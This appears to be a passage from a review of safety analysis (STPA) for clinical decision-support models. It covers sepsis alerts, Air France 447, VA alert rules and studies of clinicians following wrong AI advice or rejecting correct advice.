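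They also considered a driver whose beliefs are all correct. This driver knows that there is an obstacle and that the computer has not reacted yet, but may still wait for it to act. The driver may also not know that the brake pedal works while the car is parking itself. Similarly, after a correct alert, a doctor who agrees that the patient probably has sepsis may still delay antibiotics until a blood test confirms it. Analysts who look only for false beliefs will miss this kind of scenario.

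Green and colleagues distinguish between a driver who believes that there is no pedestrian and one who knows that they don't know whether there is one. Only the second has a reason to look. Advice from a model can make a decision less safe than no advice would, by removing this kind of doubt. For example, a doctor who is unsure whether a patient has sepsis may plan to visit. A low score can convince the doctor that the patient is well, and the doctor then cancels the visit.

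The parking study also compared four versions of the system. As the system took over more of the task, the number of unsafe control actions by the computer rose from 5 to 28, while the driver's stayed between 38 and 44. These counts do not measure how dangerous each version is, but they suggest that analysts of automated systems still have plenty of human behaviour to examine. This applies even more to the ward, where the doctor makes every treatment decision.

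*A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (2024) notes that the extension's diagram puts the human at the top, which suits a person who supervises a machine. But on a ward where managers require a response to every alert, analysts have to add the managers above the doctor. Otherwise, they may mistake the doctor's obedience to a rule for a personal choice.

### Beliefs about the model itself

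A doctor needs beliefs about the sepsis model, as well as about the patient, to judge how much weight to give its score. Beliefs about the sepsis model don't clearly fit any of France and Thomas's three kinds of belief, because the process the doctor controls is the patient. Leveson and Thomas give a human controller a separate mental model of the automation, and analysts can likewise add one for a system that gives advice.

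The doctor first needs to know where the model is weak. Leveson and Thomas warn that automation easily confuses people if it behaves one way most of the time and differently in a few special cases. A sepsis model may do well with patients who have ordinary pneumonia and badly with patients who have no fever. After months of good results, a doctor has little reason to suspect that the next patient is an exception.

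The doctor also needs to know what data the model uses. If it uses only vital signs and laboratory results, a low score does not account for the family's report that the patient has become confused. A doctor who assumes the model also uses the nursing notes will think the low score accounts for the confusion and indicates that it is harmless.

Finally, the doctor needs to know when the model has changed. Leveson and Thomas describe aircraft whose manufacturers can update the software over the internet without involving the pilots or the airline's maintenance staff. Suppose half the ward's alerts are correct, and doctors have learned to act on them. A new version gives alerts earlier, but only one in five is correct. A doctor who doesn't know about the update will still assume that half the alerts are correct, and will greatly overestimate the risk.

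*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) offers templates for finding such scenarios, written for analysts without much training in human factors. In one, a person who rarely encounters errors skips a required check to save time. Experiments are needed to measure how often people do this. In another, a person treats an input as a direct indication of the system's state when it measures something else. This could happen with the neonatal model that Rismani and colleagues analysed, if it had learned to detect doctors' suspicion of infection. A doctor who took the score as a measure of infection itself would then mistake a colleague's suspicion for new evidence.

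Mistaken beliefs about automation have contributed to accidents. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, examines Asiana Airlines flight 214. The pilot raised the nose while the aircraft was flying slowly with its engines at idle. In Thomas's analysis, the pilot believed the autothrottle, which controls engine power, would "wake up" and increase thrust. However, the autothrottle was in a mode where it would not increase thrust.

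### Air France 447

France and Thomas demonstrated their extension on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The aircraft's automation followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about how people form beliefs around automation, not about how learned models fail.

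Ice blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight control system also switched from "normal law", in which it protects against a stall, to "alternate law", in which the pilots could stall the aircraft. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The usual way to recover is to lower the nose.

France and Thomas take "aircraft collides with terrain" as the accident to prevent and "loss of lift during flight" as the hazard. They list four unsafe control actions for "increase pitch", which means raising the nose. They then trace the causes of one of these, in which the pilot increases pitch while the aircraft is in a stall or approaching one.

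Their scenario shows how this could have seemed reasonable. The pilot may have wanted to climb to clear skies, where the aircraft would be easier to control. The pilot may also have believed that the aircraft was not stalling, that normal law was still in effect, and that its protections would prevent a stall. With too little training in high-altitude stalls, the pilot neither expected one nor recognised the shaking as a sign of it. France and Thomas therefore suggest a clearer indication of the change to alternate law and better training.

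They present this as one of many possible scenarios, and nobody can confirm what the pilot believed. They also knew how the flight had ended, so their example shows that the extension can organise the causes of a known accident, which is easier than predicting one.

Other accounts of the official investigation give examples of the four causes of a flawed process model. The inconsistent airspeeds were wrong information. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots referring to it, so they may have ignored or misunderstood correct information. The most direct evidence of a stall was missing because the cockpit had no direct display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. According to France and Thomas, the pilots realised too late that normal law was no longer in effect.

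The part of the cockpit most like an advisory model is the flight director, which shows the pilot what pitch and roll to fly but leaves the pilot to move the controls. France and Thomas never mention it in the text of their analysis, but the official investigators did consider it. AINonline's *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands* (2012) reports that the flight recorder had not captured the flight director's behaviour, so investigators had to reconstruct it. Even if the reconstructed commands match the pilot's movements, the pilot may not have been following them.

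The investigators still thought the risk serious enough to recommend a change. Agarwal reports in Bangalore Aviation that they wanted the European regulator to require Airbus to review the flight director's design, so that in a stall it might either disengage permanently or display "appropriate orders".

Analysts can add the flight director to France and Thomas's scenario fairly easily. A control structure by Thomas for a similar system already shows the flight director's guidance going up to the crew, alongside the autopilot's mode and status. If the guidance is to raise the nose, a pilot may follow it out of habit, in which case it affects the decision directly. It may also create a false belief, if the pilot infers from it that the computers have reliable speed data and that the aircraft cannot be stalling. These are possibilities for analysts to examine, not findings about flight 447.

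A doctor using a learned model may have less information to work with than these pilots. Engineers specified what alternate law does, so pilots can read in a manual which protections they have lost. A sepsis model has no such specification of where it performs poorly, and the hospital may find out only by testing the model or by missing a patient with sepsis.

### Scenarios for the ward

Before compiling the ward's scenarios, analysts can check their coverage with a scheme by Thomas that Harrington applies to health care. It divides scenarios according to where the control loop goes wrong:

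- The controller has adequate information but still acts unsafely.
- The information does not adequately show the true state.
- The controller gives a safe command, but the process does not receive it properly.
- The process receives a safe command but does not respond as it should.

An advisory model contributes mainly to the first two. An antibiotic order that never reaches the pharmacy belongs to the third, and an infection that resists the drug belongs to the fourth. Analysts still have to examine both, but the model's advice may play no part in them.

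The scenarios below cover all six of the doctor's unsafe control actions. Each starts with the patient's true condition, then describes the model's output, what the doctor comes to believe, and the action that follows.

| Patient's true condition | Model's output | Doctor's belief | Doctor's action | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No infection; recovering from surgery with a fast heart rate | High score and alert | The patient has an infection, because the score is high | Orders antibiotics [UCA-2] | Misleading information |
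| Sepsis | Alert with "30% risk" | This is probably not sepsis and can wait | Orders antibiotics hours later [UCA-3] | Correct information misread |
| Sepsis | Correct alert, after nine false ones that shift | This is another false alarm | Closes the alert and does not order antibiotics [UCA-1] | Correct information ignored |
| Sepsis that began in the last few hours | Low score based on six-hour-old vital signs | The patient is stable now | Visits late and orders antibiotics late [UCA-3] | Late information |
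| Sepsis | No score, because the link to the record has failed | No alert means low risk | Does not examine the patient or order antibiotics [UCA-1] | Silence taken as an all-clear |
| Blood clot in the lung | Alert triggered by fast breathing and heart rate | Sepsis explains all the signs | Treats for sepsis and does not order a scan for a clot [UCA-5] | Misleading information ends the search for other causes |
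| Sepsis, with a fever lowered by paracetamol | Falling score | The antibiotics have cured the infection | Stops antibiotics too soon [UCA-4] | Wrong belief about what the score measures |
| Minor illness that needs no further tests | Alert from a new version that gives more false alarms | Alerts are as reliable as they were last month | Orders a full set of tests [UCA-6] | Outdated belief about the model |
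| Sepsis | Correct alert | The patient probably has sepsis | Waits for a blood test before ordering antibiotics [UCA-3] | Unsafe choice despite a correct belief |

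## Learning from published analyses of clinical decision support

The ward's scenarios come from reasoning alone, because the ward is invented and has no staff or software to check them against. Two published STPA analyses of clinical decision support are detailed enough to judge. One covers rule-based alerts shown to clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and the other covers a machine-learning model that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions.

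### Alerts at the Department of Veterans Affairs

*A Safety Management System for Health Information Technology (HIT)*, by Leveson, Thomas and colleagues, reports that the VA runs the largest integrated health system in the United States, with 170 inpatient facilities. The VA's decision support software checks patients' records against about 4,000 rules. One rule might alert the clinician when a patient has taken a certain drug for months without the recommended blood test.

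In September 2025, Thomas and colleagues published an analysis of this system that drew on interviews with VA experts, including members of the team that maintains the rules. Their control structure focuses on four controllers. Clinical councils, groups of clinicians from one specialty, decide which rules to request. The health IT team writes, deploys and repairs the rules. The decision support software applies the rules and sends the alerts. Clinicians treat patients and enter the data that the rules check. The diagram also includes the software vendor, hospital administrators, regulators and insurers, but the analysis does not cover their actions.

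The table gives five of the 13 unsafe control actions that Thomas and colleagues discuss in most detail, each with one of the causes they suggest.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical council | Does not request a new rule when the current one no longer meets clinical guidelines | Nobody tracks which rules depend on which guideline |
| Health IT team | Does not fix a broken rule | No clinician has reported the fault |
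| Decision support software | Does not generate an alert when the server is overloaded | The software assumes it has enough computing power and skips checks without warning anyone |
| Clinician | Gives a treatment that has a known harmful interaction with the patient's condition | The alert looks the same as many trivial ones |
| Clinician | Enters data in a form that cannot trigger the rules | The clinician types a drug into free-text notes and expects the software to find it there |

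The software counts as a controller in this analysis because it can create a "hard stop", which prevents a clinician from submitting an order. This is a control action even on a strict definition. An ordinary alert is closer to information, so analysts have to decide for each output whether to draw it as a control action or as information.

Some of the entries break the Handbook's rules for writing unsafe control actions. For example, the context "when the server is overloaded" is a cause of the missing alert rather than a fact about the patient. A better context would be "when the patient's new drug interacts dangerously with another one". Analysts would then look for every reason the alert might be missing. Thomas and colleagues found several of these reasons, but listed them under the clinician's actions. An outside hospital may have recorded the other drug under a different code, for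 instance, or the clinician may have ordered both drugs at once while the software checked only those already in the record.

The study's override rate of about 90% is unreliable because it includes alerts that offer only an "OK" button, which clinicians can't accept or reject. Suppose the system records 900 overrides for 1,000 alerts, counting every "OK"-only alert as an override. If 500 of the alerts had only an "OK" button, clinicians overrode 400 of the other 500, or 80%. If 800 had only an "OK" button, they overrode 100 of the other 200, or 50%.

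Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the data need cleaning but still take the figure as a sign that alerts get in the way of care. The interviews support that conclusion better than the figure does. Clinicians often have to sign off on an alert about an impossible task before they can reach the next screen, and after enough of these they may stop trusting the alerts that matter.

### The loop that maintains the advice

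The ward analysis has so far covered one loop, in which a doctor treats a patient and observes the result. The VA study shows another, in which the councils and the health IT team control the rules and get feedback from clinicians' experience of using them. If this loop fails, clinicians get worse advice, no matter how carefully they read it.

In Kim's example, a rule for blood-test alerts identifies a drug by an internal code. The code changes, nobody updates the rule, and the alert no longer appears when it should. The health IT team may think another group has already updated the rule, or may take the absence of alerts as a sign that the rule is working. The second mistake is the same one a doctor makes in believing that a patient without an alert must be well, but the team's mistake can affect every patient who takes the drug.

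At the VA, the people who could correct such a belief get little information. According to Thomas and colleagues, three or four people manage all the rules, and they learn about a broken one mainly when a clinician chooses to submit a ticket. The logs they need to diagnose a fault are available for only 30 days. The system records how often clinicians override each rule, but nobody is responsible for reviewing those figures. When the VA investigates harm to a patient, the findings do not reach the health IT team, even if a rule directly caused the harm.

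About a third of the rules come ready-made from the software vendor. The VA is several versions behind on some of them because the vendor does not reliably announce updates. The VA carefully documents why it approves each rule but does not link this explanation to the rule in use, so someone who wants to repair the rule later may not know what it was for.

No clinician has formal responsibility for checking that a rule still does more good than harm. Many groups assume that the health IT team does this, but the team sees its job as technical. One rule updates the weight that the software uses to calculate drug doses. It is useful on hospital wards, where doctors often forget to enter the weight, but cancer specialists need the weight to stay fixed throughout a course of chemotherapy. When a chemotherapy patient is weighed at a primary care clinic, the rule changes the weight, and staff have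 to review the chemotherapy plan by hand. The rule works as written, so a search for broken rules would not find this problem.

The same loop exists on the invented ward:

| Part of the loop | VA rules | The ward's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Clinical councils and health IT team | Managers who set the alert threshold; developers |
| Control actions | Request, write, fix and install rules | Change the threshold; retrain, replace or withdraw the model |
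| Controlled process | The rules and their alerts | The model and its alerts |
| Feedback | Voluntary tickets, 30 days of logs, override figures that nobody reviews | Missed cases, false alarms, doctors' reports |
| A dangerous belief | No tickets means the rule works | The model is as accurate as on the day the hospital installed it |

Analysts can therefore add unsafe control actions for the people behind the model:

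- UCA-7: The managers do not lower the alert threshold when patients with sepsis are going without alerts [H-1].
- UCA-8: The developers install a new version when it misses more patients with sepsis than the old one [H-1].

Thomas and colleagues mainly propose giving each rule a formal owner, who would watch for changes in guidelines and for unintended effects. Leveson and colleagues add that clinicians could have a button to mark a rule as useful. This would help identify annoying alerts, but clinicians can press the button only when an alert appears. To find missing alerts, somebody has to compare the patients who turned out to be ill with those who had alerts.

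The evidence for these maintenance problems is fairly good, since staff were describing their own work. The evidence that the problems harm patients is weaker, because the scenarios describe what could happen and the study does not measure how often it does. Many of the scenarios also came from the interviews, so the study cannot show how much STPA found that good interviews alone would have missed.

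### From written rules to learned models

Most of the VA findings concern people and data, so they should apply to learned models too. A doctor can dismiss a learned model's alert as easily as a rule's. Like a rule, the model may receive no data about a drug that someone entered as free text, and an overloaded server can delay its alerts. It also needs an owner, and its developers need to hear about the harm it contributes to.

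Learned models may avoid some of these problems. A hospital has far fewer items to maintain with one sepsis model than with 4,000 rules. The model also gives a score, so the hospital can reserve its most intrusive alerts for the patients at highest risk.

Other findings apply less well to learned models because they depend on people being able to read the rule. Someone who suspects that the blood-test rule is broken can look up the drug code, or create a test patient and see whether the alert appears. A learned model may miss a patient even though its software runs as designed, and there may be no single line of code to correct. Retraining it to catch that patient can change many other patients' scores. The VA could link each rule to the reason for it, but the developers of a learned model can only document what data they used, which patients they intended it for and how well it did in tests.

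A similar problem has affected safety standards. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that health-software standards such as NHS Digital's in England assumed that people write the program explicitly.

Learned models also need longer records than rules do. Suppose the invented ward admits ten patients with sepsis a month, and the model misses two of them on average. A change in the laboratory's equipment then doubles that average to four. Even at the old rate, the model would miss four or more in about one month in eight by chance, so staff with only 30 days of logs could not be confident that anything had changed. Over a year, the model would miss about 48 of 120 patients instead of 24, a difference that would almost never occur by chance. The ward would therefore need to keep its logs much longer than the VA does,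 and to record which patients turned out to have sepsis.

### A diagnosis system drawn as a controller

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) applied STPA directly to a learned model in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. The system they studied classifies a magnified photograph of a skin lesion as either a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole), and is also meant to explain its answer. They analyzed only the interaction between clinician and system, leaving out faults in the data, the learning algorithm and the imaging equipment.

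They treat the clinician as a human controller and the diagnosis system as an automated one. Their five control actions are:

- The system provides a diagnosis.
- The clinician asks for clarification.
- The explanation module provides an explanation.
- The clinician verifies the diagnosis.
- The clinician makes the final diagnostic decision.

The analysis identifies 12 unsafe control actions and 22 loss scenarios. In one scenario, the system gives a technically correct explanation that does not fit the way the clinician thinks about the case, and the clinician misunderstands it.

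Hagiwara and colleagues drew the system as a controller, which led them to consider diagnoses that are wrong, late or missing. But the system has no authority over the clinician, so its diagnosis is information rather than a command. The diagram shows the patient and the treatment only as background, and none of the five actions is an order for a biopsy or an operation, so the analysis stops one step before anything is done to the patient.

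A more serious problem is that the list of hazards includes items that are causes by the Handbook's rules. The list begins with "Clinician relies too heavily on CADx system (automation bias)", where CADx means computer-aided diagnosis, and continues with the opposite tendency, an aversion to algorithms. The hazard would be "a patient with melanoma goes without treatment".

The difference affects what the analysis can find. Hagiwara and colleagues list automation bias again in the fourth step, among the factors that explain unsafe control actions, which makes it a cause of itself. An analysis that started from the untreated melanoma would also have to include cases where a doctor suspected cancer but had no biopsy appointment to offer, or never opened the image.

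Inverting these hazards also produces poor safety constraints. A designer cannot implement the constraint "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system, and nobody can check it without knowing when the system was wrong. Another constraint requires that the clinician's understanding "must align with the CADx system's outputs". Hagiwara and colleagues probably mean that clinicians should understand what an output means, but the literal wording would require clinicians to agree with a wrong diagnosis. One of the unsafe control actions is a clinician disregarding the system's recommendations entirely, even though this is the safe choice whenever those recommendations are wrong.

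### Six guidelines and a test of explanations

Hagiwara and colleagues turned the unsafe control actions into six guidelines and built a prototype screen that follows them.

| Guideline | Problem it addresses | Feature of the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Make explanations clear | Clinicians misread unclear or misleading explanations | Structured panels and a summary by a language model |
| Show the system's status and reliability | Clinicians misread late or uncertain results | Status indicator and confidence score |
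| Explain further on request | Clinicians decide with an incomplete understanding | Buttons for further explanation |
| Encourage appropriate trust | Clinicians rely on the system too much or too little | Prompts to reflect and reminders to verify |
| Keep explanations consistent | Conflicting explanations reduce trust | Agreement score |
| Limit mental effort | Clinicians tire of making decisions | Simple layout that includes patient details |

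Readers can trace each guideline back to the unsafe control actions behind it, which makes the list more useful than general advice about trustworthy AI. But the first of the 12 unsafe control actions has no corresponding guideline.

Clinicians did not test the prototype, so nobody knows whether these features help. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that clinicians may rely too much on the language model's summary or be confused by seeing several scores at once. Marzyeh Ghassemi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, warns that explanations can cause automation bias.

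Hagiwara and colleagues instead tested whether different explanation methods agree with one another. They hoped that disagreement would identify cases where a clinician should be careful. They ran an image classifier on 40 photographs and compared two pairs of methods.

One pair of methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, marks the parts of the image that influenced the diagnosis. Agreement was measured as the area both methods marked divided by the area at least one marked, which ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical areas. The mean was 0.13. If each method marked 100 pixels, they would share about 23.

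The other pair, TCAV and SHAP, estimates how much different concepts that people can name contributed to the diagnosis. Each method gives a list of numbers, one per concept. Cosine similarity measures how closely the two lists agree, and is 1 when they are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean similarity was 0.70, but values varied widely between images, and some fell below 0.50.

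Hagiwara and colleagues conclude that disagreement between methods is a meaningful sign of risk, but their results don't establish this because they did not report whether the diagnosis was wrong more often when the methods disagreed. They found that many of the images with low agreement had ambiguous or complex patterns, which is suggestive. But they recognise that all the methods may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and that disagreement doesn't mean the diagnosis is wrong.

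The threshold for a warning is also a problem. They count agreement of 0.4 or less as low. For the overlap measure, the mean was 0.13 and the variance 0.01. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how many values can lie far above their mean, gives the largest possible share of images that reach 0.4:

0.01 / (0.01 + (0.40 − 0.13)²) ≈ 0.12.

At least 88% of the images therefore count as low agreement. Two methods that disagree on nearly every image probably do so because they work differently. Clinicians would soon learn to ignore a warning that appeared on nearly every image, as may have happened with the VA's alerts.

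Hagiwara and colleagues' worked example has the same weakness. The system diagnoses an unusual mole as melanoma with high confidence, but an agreement score of 0.363, which they call relatively low, prompts the clinician to look again. If they calculated the score as they did in the test, it is almost three times the average, so a clinician who knew the usual range would find it reassuring.

### Constraining the recommendations instead

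Developers can also try to make the advice itself safer, whatever the clinician does with it. The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a learned model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests doses for that state.

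In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS rather than STPA. AMLAS is a method for collecting evidence that a machine-learning component meets its safety requirements. They drew on expert opinion and the medical literature to define four dangerous dosing patterns, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure.

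The AI Clinician learns from records of what doctors did and whether the patients survived. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points each time a recorded decision matched one of the four patterns. The doctors' decisions matched a pattern in about 2.2% of the records, the original model's recommendations in 2.0%, and the retrained model's in 1.9%, which is 12% fewer than the doctors'.

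This shows that the penalties changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction, but Festor and colleagues did not assess what happened to patients after decisions of each kind, so we can't conclude that patients would be safer. Some of the decisions that fit the dangerous patterns may also have been good ones. When blood pressure was low, more than half of the doctors' decisions counted as dangerous. Festor and colleagues suggest that some of those patients were otherwise fairly well, and others were near death and their doctors had chosen not to treat the low pressure.

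Jia and colleagues did similar work on a related sepsis model, using a hazard analysis method called SHARD. Analysts using SHARD follow information through each step of a clinical workflow and ask whether it could be missing, unwanted, early, late or incorrect. One hazard they found was a sudden change in the vasopressor dose, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack. The original model recommended at least one very large change for 35% of the 2,160 test patients, whereas doctors had made one for 3%. After the team added the size of the change to the model's inputs and penalised large changes in training, the model's rate fell to 8%. Jia and colleagues judged that this met their requirement that the model stay close to clinical practice, although it is still more than twice the doctors' rate.

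Jia and colleagues treat automation bias as a possible cause, as the Handbook would. It is one of 19 they list for the sudden change, alongside a nurse's miscalculation and a kinked tube. This example shows that SHARD can identify human causes, although Hagiwara and colleagues argue that it gives less attention than STPA to how clinicians and AI interact. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes using both methods on one clinical robot. STPA was particularly good at identifying problems with timing, misread system states and over-reliance, and several safety requirements came from both methods.

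A constraint on recommendations reduces dangerous advice, but it cannot help a doctor who misreads or rejects good advice. Festor and colleagues left testing with bedside staff for later work. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors in a simulated intensive care unit would have stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of safe ones.

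Constraints of this kind are also harder to write for the invented ward's model. Software can recognise a dangerous dose from the dose and the patient's blood pressure, both of which are in the record. It cannot recognise a dangerously low sepsis score in the same way, because a low score is dangerous only if the patient has sepsis, which is what the model is used to detect. The developers could still stop the model from giving a score when the vital signs are more than a few hours old, and show the doctor that the score is missing.

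## Measuring how often people follow wrong advice and reject correct advice

STPA can show how a low sepsis score might lead a doctor to leave a patient untreated, but not how often doctors would make that mistake. To find out, researchers give people advice that is sometimes wrong and record how often they follow or reject it. Many count acting on wrong advice (an error of commission) separately from missing a problem the system did not flag (an error of omission).

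### Silent aids and false prompts in the cockpit

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured both errors in the late 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the project, describes how 80 students completed eight short flights on a simple simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

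The aid did not announce 6 of the 100 events and gave false prompts on another 6. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, whereas students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students followed 65% of the false prompts, although the gauges or the map contradicted the prompts.

Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall (about 89 of the 100, compared with 84 for the students without the aid) because the aid was right most of the time.

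Professional pilots also followed false prompts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire warning. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators of a fire were available. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Analysts who interview doctors about how they use a score therefore need to watch them at work as well.

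In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues attribute both kinds of error to people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. In a further experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the second person made no measurable difference to either error. Training that described the two errors reduced the number of false prompts students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6, but it did not reduce the number of events they missed. On the ward, a senior doctor who sees the same score as a colleague may miss the same patient.

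### Doctors with faulty advice

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether doctors trained in AI are still misled by a language model's mistakes. Akhtar (2025) registered the trial in advance as *Trust or Verify*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six cases.

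Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. The first group's preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of a single error because they cover all six cases. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the 14-point gap in correct diagnoses would be about 29 points in those three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice was probably larger. The result shows that wrong advice is worse than correct advice, but it doesn't show that wrong advice is worse than none, because every physician in the trial had access to advice.

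Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared wrong advice with no advice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 US clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure and gave each nine cases based on real patients. A patient might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians had no AI for the first three cases. For the other six, one group saw a model's predictions for all three conditions. The researchers chose three of these six from cases where the model had made a real mistake, so they did not have to plant errors.

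On the conditions the model got wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time with it. With AI, they treated 55% of the conditions patients did not have, up from 40%, and failed to treat 41% of the conditions patients did have, up from 31%.

For a second group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and showed a message that the model "defers to you". These clinicians gave needless treatment no more often than clinicians without AI. But they left 42% of real conditions untreated, about the same share as the group that saw wrong predictions. All of them had ticked a box confirming that a hidden prediction could be positive or negative. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took the missing prediction to mean the condition was absent. Doctors on the ward could make the same mistake when no alert arrives, and an explicit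 notice that the score is missing may not fully prevent it.

The effects in both trials are smaller than those in a well-known earlier experiment. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Even very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The effect may be larger partly because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, whereas Jabbour and colleagues compared wrong predictions with no predictions.

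### What the percentages count

Published rates of automation bias range from a few per cent to well over half, partly because researchers divide by different totals. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, report a rate of 7%. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI program. They counted automation bias when the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a clinical threshold, but the program's prediction and the expert's second estimate were both on the wrong side.

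Rosbach and colleagues then divided the number of such cases by all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the program was right. If the program had been wrong on a fifth of the images, for example, 7% of all estimates would be 35% of the estimates made with wrong advice. Comparing the 7% with Skitka's 65% would make pathologists look far more careful than students, but much of the gap could come from the different denominators.

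A person can also agree with wrong advice by coincidence, since a case that misleads the model may mislead a doctor too. When clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw the model's wrong predictions, 50% of their treatment decisions on those conditions were wrong. Without AI, 38% were wrong, so the predictions account for only about 12 of the 50 percentage points.

Some of the remaining tendency to follow wrong advice may have little to do with automation. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made diagnoses less accurate whichever label it carried. A doctor who accepts a wrong sepsis score might therefore also accept a colleague's wrong opinion.

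Following wrong advice is a behaviour that can have several causes. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" because it suggests that people simply trust the system too much. People who accept that explanation tend to respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause. Analysts can see from a rate of 40% that a loss scenario is common, but they still have to work out whether doctors misread the alert, lacked the time to check it or feared the consequences of ignoring it.

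### Rejecting correct advice

A doctor who has heard a lot about automation bias may dismiss a correct sepsis alert and leave the patient untreated. This error is harder to notice than following wrong advice because it looks like independent judgement.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed photographs of the middle ear and then saw an AI recommendation, which conflicted with their first diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the recommendation in 395 of these cases, and were then right in 379 and wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

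That leaves 71 rejections that ended in a wrong diagnosis. The AI may have been wrong in some of them too, so clinicians rejected correct advice at most 71 times. But even if the AI was right in only a third of these cases, rejecting correct advice caused more errors than accepting wrong advice.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem among professional radiologists. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI prediction and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI predictions did not reliably do so. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes,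 it is usually better to assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to have them work together.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the conventional group. The trial is weaker evidence of under-reliance than the ear study, because the physicians had to write their own questions to the model and some may never have received a good answer to reject.

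*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Medical Economics reports that adding a human to check the AI's work lowered performance where the AI alone was better than people. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

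Requiring a team of doctors and an AI to outperform the better of the two working alone is a demanding standard for a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a model. The hospital mainly needs to know whether its doctors will do better with the model than without it, and a team can outperform doctors alone while still doing worse than the AI. Experiments that give the person and the model the same case file also leave little room for a justified refusal. Nurse Adam Hart, for example, refused to give intravenous fluids because of a dialysis catheter that Hart had noticed at the bedside.

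### Adding up the two errors

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to give antibiotics, the overall error rate depends on three quantities. Let w be the share of advice that is wrong, f the rate at which people follow wrong advice, and r the rate at which they reject correct advice. With only two options, rejecting wrong advice leads to the right decision and rejecting correct advice leads to the wrong one. Therefore:

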